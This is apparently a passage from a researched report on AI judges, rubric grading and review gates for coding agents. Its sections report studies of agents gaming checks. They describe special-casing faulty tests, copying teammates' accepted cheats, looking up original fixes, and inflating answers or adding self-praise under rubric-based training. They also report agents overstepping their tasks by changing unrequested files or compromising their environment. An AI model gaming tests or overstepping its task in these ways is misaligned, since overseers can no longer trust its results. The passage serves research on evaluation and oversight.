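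The rubric can miss defects that running the code would expose. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy left a stray fragment of a function definition in one file. Python couldn't load the file, so the tests failed before starting, but the patch scored 0.943 on the rubric. The fragment was visible in the patch, and a syntax checker would have found it without running the program. However, none of the rubric's criteria required valid Python.

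Other defects are harder to find by reading a patch, because the judge doesn't see the rest of the repository and can't check whether other code relies on the old behavior. Patches that passed every test for the requested change but broke something that used to work still scored 0.684 on average.

The judge can also be wrong about code it does see. One Django issue requires a new default value for a single setting. Four patches made only that change, yet three scored 0.762 and the fourth scored 0.238. Neither study measured how often the judge's verdicts are wrong, which would require people to mark the same criteria. If developers train agents on the scores, these errors become more serious because an agent could learn to exploit them.

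Faros' *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* gives one estimate of how common each kind of disagreement is. It examines 152 patches, from about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, that failed the tests but scored above the average for passing patches. A model sorted the patches by cause.

| Why the patch failed | Share |
|---|---|
| Right approach, spoiled by a small fault | 47% |
| Valid, but designed differently from the human fix | 23% |
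| Mechanical breakage, such as a broken import | 12% |
| Incomplete, or with placeholder code | 9% |
| Did what was asked but broke something else | 7% |
| The rubric itself was bad | 1% |

Faros considers the score to be working properly for roughly three quarters of these patches, since a patch that nearly works deserves more credit than one that achieves nothing. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a gate should have blocked those patches because they were broken. Only the 23% with a different design were good code that the tests had wrongly failed. The categories also overlap, because the post gives a broken import as an example of both a small fault and a mechanical breakage.

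A team that has working tests can require a patch to pass both the tests and the rubric. This requirement would have stopped all 152 of these patches, including the good ones. Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining rubric scores with tests written by an agent picked better patches than either did alone.

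## How far AI judges agree with people about coding agents' work

Unlike those two rubric studies, three benchmarks from 2026 compare AI judges with people grading the same work. Together, they measure three easily confused properties: whether a judge repeats its verdicts, whether it agrees with other judges, and whether it is right.

Suppose 100 patches for the invoice export include 20 broken ones. Judge A rejects five broken patches whose faults are obvious from the text. Judge B, a different model, rejects the same five. Judge C rejects the 40 longest patches, which include eight broken ones, two of which A also rejected. Each judge gives the same verdicts every time it runs.

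| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge with itself | 100% | 1.00 |
| A with C | 59% | 0.00 |
| A with B | 100% | 1.00 |
| A with the truth | 85% | 0.35 |

C is perfectly consistent but agrees with A only as often as chance predicts. A and B agree on everything and approve the same 15 broken patches. A's 85% agreement with the truth looks high because most of the patches are fine, but A catches only 25% of the broken ones.

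### Narrow questions about finished work

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three properties. Its benchmark has 284 tasks in which an agent answers questions about a codebase, writes tests or refactors code (restructures it without changing what it does). Software engineers wrote the criteria, between 10 and 17 per task on average.

| Property | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
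| Repeats itself | Claude Opus 4.5, five runs on 30 answers | Same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 items |
| Agrees with other judges | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Kappa of 0.74 to 0.84 over 1,306 verdicts |
| Agrees with people | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Kappa of 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88 on 200 gradings |

Opus 4.5 is the only model in both the first and third tests. Its average kappa was 0.98 between its own runs but 0.88 with people. Although the samples differ, this suggests that it would repeat most of the verdicts on which it disagreed with people. If so, running the judge several times and taking a majority vote would correct few of them. The repeat test kept the rubric fixed, so it doesn't measure the larger variation that Gerek and colleagues found between regenerated rubrics.

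Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the agreement between judges to criteria that each check one thing and can be understood on their own. One criterion is whether a refactoring moves a buffer out of a particular file and into a shared package. The refactoring fails if the old copy is still in the file. The judge is instructed not to consider whether the change is desirable, because the engineers who wrote the criterion have already decided that. Three experts also reviewed every task, and the researchers removed criteria that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

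This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't give the same judges broad criteria for comparison. Removing ambiguous criteria would raise agreement whether or not the remaining ones were narrow.

A judge with a kappa of 0.88 can still give many wrong results when one failed criterion is enough to reject the work, as it is for this benchmark's questions about code. If yes and no verdicts are about equally common, that kappa corresponds to disagreement on about 6% of criteria. A judge that wrongly failed 6% of met criteria, with independent errors, would pass a perfect answer to a ten-criterion task only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). Real errors probably cluster on a few difficult criteria, which would mean fewer perfect answers are rejected. Even so, a gate with this rule needs a judge that is very rarely wrong about any one criterion.

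### Why a long log is harder to judge

Some questions concern what an agent did along the way, so the judge has to read a log of its actions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that overstep their task, for example by changing files or settings the user never mentioned. Programs check most of the rules, but an AI judge checks four of them. To test the judges, three annotators labeled each of 200 runs, and the majority label became the reference. The table shows raw agreement with that label, followed by kappa.

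| Check | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it leave its environment intact? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it use reasonable resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

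Based on the raw percentages, Do and colleagues' main text describes the judges as agreeing well with people on everything except instruction following. The kappas in the appendix, which correct for chance agreement, support this only for Gemini on file reading. One answer to the file question was so common that a judge giving it every time would have matched people in roughly 86% of runs, and the other two judges did no better than that.

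The researchers attribute the near-zero kappas in the last two rows largely to how rare violations were. Rare violations can lower kappa, but they also mean the high percentages are weak evidence of reliable judging. If all 200 runs entered each comparison, the published figures for the environment check fit only one set of counts: the annotators found one violation, all three judges missed it, and Gemini flagged about 14 other runs. The benchmark also used Gemini to find that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs on one group of tasks. That finding may be correct, but this test gives little reason to trust it.

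Whether an agent followed instructions is harder to judge than whether it read a file, because the evidence is spread over the whole log. To confirm that the agent opened a file, the judge needs to find only one line. Suppose the user asked the invoice agent to fix the crash, add a test and leave the spreadsheet export alone. The agent might add the test at step 12 and delete it at step 40, or change the export at step 20 and restore it at step 35. The judge has to track every change to know the final state of the code. It also has to confirm that every requirement was met, so overlooking one failure makes the verdict wrong.

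Do and colleagues examined the judges' reasoning and found most disagreements in runs with exceptionally long logs. People may find these runs difficult too. The reference is the annotators' majority vote, which doesn't show how often they agreed with each other, so some of Gemini's 28% disagreement with it may come from tasks that were open to interpretation.

A team could avoid part of the problem by having the judge examine the project's final state rather than reconstruct it from the log. Ordinary software can list which files changed, as most of this benchmark's checks do. The judge would then need the log only for actions that leave no trace in the files.

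### Broad questions about quality

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE2EVAL*, asked AI judges for something closer to a reviewer's overall opinion. They rebuilt tasks from real users' sessions and had a judge grade the results from 0 to 2 on 11 dimensions, using the source code and, for four dimensions, evidence from running the program. To test the judge, they had two people independently grade 56 pieces of work. A third person then read their grades and reasons, inspected the work and set a reference grade.

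The table shows kappa between the two people and the average kappa between the judge and each person. The weights come from experts' views of how much each dimension matters to users.

| Dimension | Weight | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and technical choices | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Authenticity of data | 7.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Presentation of information | 5% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
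| Feature richness | 2.5% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Whether the code runs | 20% | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Whether it meets the requirements | 22.5% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Interface and interaction | 7.5% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Time and memory use | 5% | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| All 11 dimensions, weighted | 100% | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The judge matched people on architecture and came fairly close on whether the data was authentic. It did much worse than people on whether the code runs, whether it meets the requirements and how the interface works, which together carry half the weight. On feature richness, the judge agreed with the reference slightly more than the two people did (0.135 against 0.123), which Shi and colleagues also count as a success. Both figures are poor, though, and the two people agreed with each other much more than the judge agreed with them.

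Comparisons with the human reference generally favor the people, because the third person read their reasons before setting it, so the table compares the judge directly with each person. The results could also be biased toward the judge, because the researchers revised its instructions over several rounds to bring it closer to the reference, apparently on these same 56 pieces of work. Agreement on new work could therefore be lower.

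The paper's strongest claim is that the judge matched people on whether work was usable at all (graded above 0), with 93.0% agreement compared with 92.9% for the human graders. The judge's figure isn't corrected for chance. If only 7% of the reference grades were 0, a judge that never gave a 0 would also reach 93%. The judge's grades were within one point of the reference in 97.5% of cases, but on a scale from 0 to 2, a judge that always answered 1 would reach 100%.

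People also agreed far less with each other on these broad dimensions than the judges in *SWE Atlas* agreed with people on narrow ones. On readability, the two graders' kappa was zero. When two people disagree, no judge can match both, however refined it is. Before automating a criterion, a team could have two developers apply it separately to the same changes, then rewrite or drop it if their verdicts don't match.

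### What expert graders noticed

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. When people graded the work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

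The graders in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also had a rubric, and the leading models in an earlier round completed about two thirds of it. The study shows that a model can earn most of the available credit without producing anything the employer would accept from its staff. Similarly, a patch can score 0.93 and miss its one essential criterion. Because the graders had a rubric, the study doesn't show that free judgment succeeds where rubrics fail.

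Experts are also more likely to notice faults that a narrow criterion wouldn't cover. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Suppose a checklist requires a research plan to state a question, name a data source and describe a method. A plan that copies a well-known study would meet all three requirements, and only someone who knew the field would object. Similarly, a report that includes the most important result in a list of 20 satisfies a criterion requiring it to mention that result, even if a reader would never find it there.

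An expert who has seen such a failure can improve the next rubric by adding a criterion for it, such as requiring the main result in the first paragraph. The new criterion doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought of. In code, such a failure might be a patch that meets every criterion but adds a third way of doing something the project already has two ways of doing.

Epoch AI's study is limited as evidence about code review because it applies one employer's standard and its tasks include graphic design and research planning. Its finding that the models preferred their own output to better human work seems more likely to carry over to code review.

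Such self-preference would make a judge lenient towards code from the same model. Raghavendra and colleagues used Opus 4.5 to grade newer Claude models alongside their competitors. They also compared several judges' verdicts with people's on answers from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Opus 4.5 agreed with people more than the other judges did, so any favoritism was probably small, but the published figures don't separate its verdicts on its own answers from those on GPT-5's. Asking whether an old function is still in a file also leaves less room for preference than asking which of two reports is better.

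### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Kerner describes a survey, released by the publication LeadDev and sponsored by CodeRabbit, in which 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit benefits if this practice looks risky. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the results don't show that agents are reviewing alone.

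A second review helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss a share m of faulty changes, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. With a detection rate of 80%, m is 0.2. Out of 100 faulty changes:

| Reviewers | Missed by all | Combined detection |
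|---|---|---|
| One at 80% | 20 | 80% |
| Two at 80%, fully correlated | 20 | 80% |
| Two at 80%, correlation of 0.5 | 12 | 88% |
| Two at 80%, independent | 4 | 96% |
| One at 80% and one at 40%, independent | 12 | 88% |

A second reviewer that is fully correlated with the first adds nothing, however good it is. An independent reviewer that catches only 40% of faults adds as much as a half-correlated one that catches 80%. However, independent reviewers also reject more good changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good changes and either can block a merge, two independent reviewers reject almost 10%, while two fully correlated ones reject 5%.

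An agent reviewing its own code may do worse than the table suggests. It corrects the faults it notices while writing, so the ones left in the finished change are those it has already overlooked or misunderstood. An agent that detects 80% of the faults in other people's code could therefore detect a much smaller share in its own. If it misread the request, for instance by assuming that every invoice should have a blank address, it may make the same mistake when it checks the result.

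A fresh session without the agent's earlier reasoning might remove some of that dependence, and a model from another company might remove more. In *SWE Atlas*, judges from different companies agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with people, as measured by kappa. This is mildly encouraging, because judges that shared many mistakes should agree with each other more than with people. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different model versions. Running the code probably gives more independence than any second reading, since a test can expose a fault in code that looks correct to every model.

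Human review isn't fully independent either if people concentrate on what the AI reviewer flags. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches the tool's false alarms but doesn't cover faults the tool missed. Of the respondents, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

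A team can estimate how often its reviewers miss the same faults by planting faults in a sample of changes and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults and their misses are independent, about four faults should get past both. If 15 get past both, the second reviewer has caught only five of the 20 that the first missed. Only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organizations track even how many defects get past review.

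## What happens when agents are trained against a rubric

A judge's errors do more damage when developers use its scores to train an agent. Training makes the agent more likely to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including work the judge overrates.

### From score to reward

The rubric training studies below mostly use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and a judge scores each against the rubric. Each score R then becomes an "advantage":

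advantage = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the invoice fix and the judge scores them 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the last attempt has an advantage of +1.67. It gets the same advantage whether it is better or the judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes rubric rewards for software agents. Its criteria for each issue cover which files matter, what kind of edit to make and whether the agent wastes steps.

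Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A model can learn to exploit the bias in a judge's scores but not the random noise, because bias depends on something in the answer that the model can change, such as its tone. Reward hacking can be defined as training in which the bias grows while true quality stays level or falls. If a judge wrongly rewards a trick that appears in 1% of answers, the error would barely affect a comparison of two agents, but training could spread the trick to most of an agent's answers.

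In one experiment, researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tested four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature had accompanied good answers early on. In the other two runs, the model may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

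### When the judge marks criteria wrongly

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem without planting a bias. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions rather than write code. In each domain, they trained it once with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria, but their marks weren't used in training.

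Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three reference judges rejected.

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference judges before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with reference judges before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the reference judges rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
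| New credit that the reference judges rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training score rose until near the end. The reference score for medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

Agreement of 83% wasn't good enough for training, because that figure covers every criterion, while training responds only to differences between answers, and the judge's errors came to account for many of those differences. The share of wrong credit rose by about as much in models with 14 or 32 billion parameters as in the one with 7 billion.

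The researchers had a model sort 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In about 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or had left unsupported. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, divided among the three types in nearly the same proportions.

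In a code rubric, a criterion such as "handles a missing address and adds a test for it" could cause the first kind of error. Splitting the criterion in two would probably help, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

The researchers found a warning sign that takes less compute than running three reference judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the reference score, while nothing in the training score indicated a problem.

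In the same analysis, the untrained model scored 0.75 on medical questions when given the criteria in its prompt, about twice the best score from training with the weaker judge. If a rubric exists before the work starts, showing it to the agent may therefore help more than training on it, although an agent that can read the criteria can also exploit what they leave out.

### When the rubric leaves things out

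A better judge can't make up for a missing criterion. If an invoice patch meets every criterion but also adds 400 lines of needless code, the judge can score each criterion correctly and still give the patch full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the medical model trained with the stronger judge. When the reference judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

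| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

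The ratings may overstate the decline. The judges were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The factual correctness scale also counts false claims, so a longer answer scores lower even if the same share of its claims is false. During training, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion. On a separate set of health questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. No human experts rated overall quality, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

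Code rubrics include criteria about what to avoid, such as weakening tests. Gerek and colleagues found that these criteria did little to separate good patches from bad ones, but they could matter more in training. If weakening a test raises the reward and no criterion penalizes it, the agent will learn to do it more often.

### Evidence from web pages and bug fixes

There is less evidence from software. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained models to build web pages and used judges to score the results against a rubric. When the judge was given only the code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing ever longer code. When the judge was also given recordings of a program clicking through the page, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher.

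Tests can also be a poor reward. The team trained another model to fix bugs, with a pass on the tests as its reward, and it learned shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. A monitor that penalized these shortcuts during training made a large difference. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
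| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model looks worse if judged by tests alone. However, the same monitor both penalized shortcuts and counted them, so any shortcut it didn't detect counts as an honest pass.

### Rubrics for tasks that can't be done

A rubric may give no credit for reporting that a task can't be done as stated, even when that is the right response. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested this with questions that couldn't be answered from the supplied documents. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these questions, and an attacking model then wrote answers designed to score well. A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one.

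One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the lack of trials as a reason to answer 0.0%. The answer "0.0%" scored 100, while an honest explanation that the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

The attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of rubrics, depending on which model had written them. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, it exploited 36% to 98% of the models' rubrics, but none of the rubrics that correctly reflected the limits of the evidence. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the rates on these questions, but the attacker still exploited at least 22% of each model's rubrics.

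The exact rates are uncertain. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the rate was 33% or 76%, depending on which model checked the answers for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues didn't train a model on these rubrics, and none of the questions involved software. A similar problem could arise in coding when a test expects the wrong value. If the rubric gives credit only for passing tests, an agent that reports the faulty test scores lower than one that makes it pass anyway.

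### Hiding criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Suppose one answer scores eight points above its group's average because of a single criterion, and another scores eight points above because of eight criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both answers keep four points of that lead on average. But the first keeps either all eight points or none, while the second usually keeps between two and six, so a trick that satisfies only one criterion earns a more variable reward. The researchers offer this as intuition, not an established explanation.

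They trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and measured progress on separate benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

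| Criteria hidden | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout makes the later decline smaller but doesn't prevent it. Ordinary training, stopped at its peak, would have scored higher than all of the later averages with dropout. But finding the peak requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token. In the medical runs, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

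Randomly hiding criteria during training works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria state the same requirement and the trainer hides each independently with a 50% chance, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and hiding them together improved results further. Neither version can penalize a fault that the rubric never mentions.

### Repairing the rubric before training

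*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for missing criteria before training starts. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric might check only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks until the revision adds a check on the location.

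The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. The gains over one-attempt rubrics were smaller on the two sets of coding questions, at 3.4 and 2.7 points. The percentages for the first set are consistent with a total of 73 pairs, so the 3.4-point gain amounts to only two or three pairs.

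The researchers also trained three small models on general chat requests. Models trained with repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that adjusted for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the study didn't track how the training score diverged from a stronger judge's score. The method also relies on a model to recognize defects, so it may miss defects that the model doesn't understand.

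### Copying a cheat without training

Agents can also adapt to what a gate accepts while their weights stay fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on programming tasks with about 20,000 agents. Each task in the main experiments had a faulty test that expected a wrong value, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to write special code for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote special code to make the faulty test pass.

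Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents whose record included a cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work.

Part of that difference may come from the problems, since teams with a cheat already in their record were probably working on easier ones to cheat on. Later experiments avoided this by planting the record. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no cheat and 96% did when it held one accepted cheat. The rates were 9% and 86% with GPT-4.1, and 17% and 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

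The 44% is high because those agents knew the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents with this information cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents without it. Neither group had seen an example of cheating.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did on its first attempt. Whether an agent copies a cheat it sees therefore seems to depend on the setting as well as the model.

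Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Other agents can still learn from a rejected entry how to pass the test. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

An honest agent's warnings worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% did if it was labeled as accepted. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. Starting a new session removed most of this effect. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39%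 and 32%.

### Why errors at a gate aren't independent

The formula in the first section, N × p × (1 − c × d), treats p, the share of harmful items, as fixed. Vaid's results show that the gate's decisions can change p.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 7% of which are cheats, and a reviewer catches 171 of every 172 cheats. On average, about 0.4 cheats get through. If the agents can see rejected cheats and 34% of the changes are cheats, about two get through. The reviewer is just as accurate, but almost five times as many cheats pass. Each cheat that passes is also recorded as accepted, which encourages more copying.

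One missed cheat can therefore lead to many more. In a team of 16, the other 15 agents can see an accepted cheat, and at a rate of 94%, about 14 of them would cheat too. A reviewer that independently stops 90% of cheats would let through an average of 1.4 of those 14. If it missed the first cheat because of a blind spot that the copies also exploit, it would let through all 14. Agents in Vaid's first experiment wrote their own code instead of pasting the cheat, so a reviewer might catch some of the copies. Still, a detection rate measured on unrelated faults could greatly overstate how well the gate stops copied cheats.

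Training has a similar effect over a longer period. By late in training, a judge's earlier verdicts have shaped the model, so the model's answers are more likely to contain whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

Vaid's tasks probably make agents more likely to copy a cheat than ordinary tasks would, because no honest solution could pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Hu and colleagues had an agent combine several teammates' solutions, and the result almost never contained a cheat if an honest teammate's code had also passed. Agents are therefore most likely to copy cheats where a test is wrong or a task is too hard for them.

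A separate reviewing agent helps, but Hu and colleagues found that such reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the reviewers accepted more cheats when they knew the code had passed the tests, much as mammogram readers missed more cancers when an AI system hadn't marked them. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid didn't test this.

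## How human review is rationed when output exceeds it

A reviewer can stop a copied cheat only if they have time to read the change that contains it. When agents produce more than people can read, some changes get little review or none, often without anyone deciding which. Osmani cites Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers, in which pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high AI adoption. Osmani says this happened because reviewers fell behind and merging unread code became normal, even on teams with disciplined engineering practices. The company that doubled its pull requests came to rely on automated reviewers in much the same way.

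Other teams and platforms have chosen what people will stop checking. They do it in four main ways.

### Slowing the inflow

The software developer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that a team has to limit incoming work when it arrives faster than the team can process it. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. In a backlog like that, many pull requests become impossible to merge because the rest of the code has since changed.

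The project behind Pi, a coding agent that Ronacher helps maintain, automatically closes every issue and pull request from people its maintainers haven't approved. *Building Pi With Pi* reports that outsiders submitted 3,145 issues and pull requests over 90 days, and the project closed 2,504 of them on arrival. That left about seven a day open instead of 35. The maintainers later reopened 17% of the closed items and merged 60 of the 714 closed pull requests.

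At least 8% of those pull requests were worth having. The other 654 may include more good ones that nobody examined closely. But wrongly closing a pull request leaves the code as it was, and a maintainer can reopen the request. The policy is fairly safe for a project where losing some contributions and discouraging some newcomers is acceptable. It would be harder to use inside a company, especially one that judges its engineers by merged pull requests.

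It also relies on trust in people rather than in particular changes, so an approved contributor can still submit agent-written code without reading it. The contributing guide for pi requires authors to run the project's checks and tests before submitting, and anyone who floods the tracker with automated issues risks a permanent block.

AutoGPT, another open-source agent project, uses a legal agreement to slow the inflow of pull requests. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, contributors must sign it in a browser while logged in to GitHub, and the project closes pull requests left unsigned for a week. Agents seldom get past this step, partly because most people don't want to give an agent that much access to their account. The signature shows that a person was involved for a minute or so, but not that they read the code. The agreement will also filter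 out fewer pull requests if people become more willing to give agents that access.

### Approving the request instead of the code

A team can instead concentrate on what it asks agents to build. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had Codex write every line of a product. The engineers set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome. An example request is that the service start in under 800 milliseconds. Codex can start the application and measure this, so nobody has to read the code to know whether the service meets the target.

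Plan approval in Claude Code is a more familiar version of the same policy, and users reject far more plans than commands. But a developer who reviews only the plan won't see where the code departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. For the invoice bug, the approved plan might affect only customers with no address, while the code blanks every customer's address.

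A test with one customer of each kind would catch that mistake. Approving only the plan is therefore safe to the extent that other checks cover the properties the team cares about. Startup time is easy to measure, but writing a test for whether another developer can understand the code next year is much harder.

### Asking only about consequential steps

Several large agent platforms ration approval by what is at stake. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. The user has to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets developers choose between a simple confirmation and handing control back to a person, who can change the details before the action goes ahead.

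Singapore's governance framework for agents names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits that users set. The AI researchers and developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that people can't approve every action in a long chain. They too would place human decisions at defined points, depending on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They would also relax the requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

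With this policy, people no longer see the steps the system classifies as routine. This is safe only if the system detects dangerous steps before they happen and the remaining steps are harmless or easy to undo. A series of routine steps can still add up to harm, as with the raw invoices sent to an auditor.

Asking less often can also improve the remaining answers, as in Turan's simulation, if the system can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. Making more actions reversible is another way to reduce the number of questions. Google Cloud, for example, recommends grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo the whole group at once.

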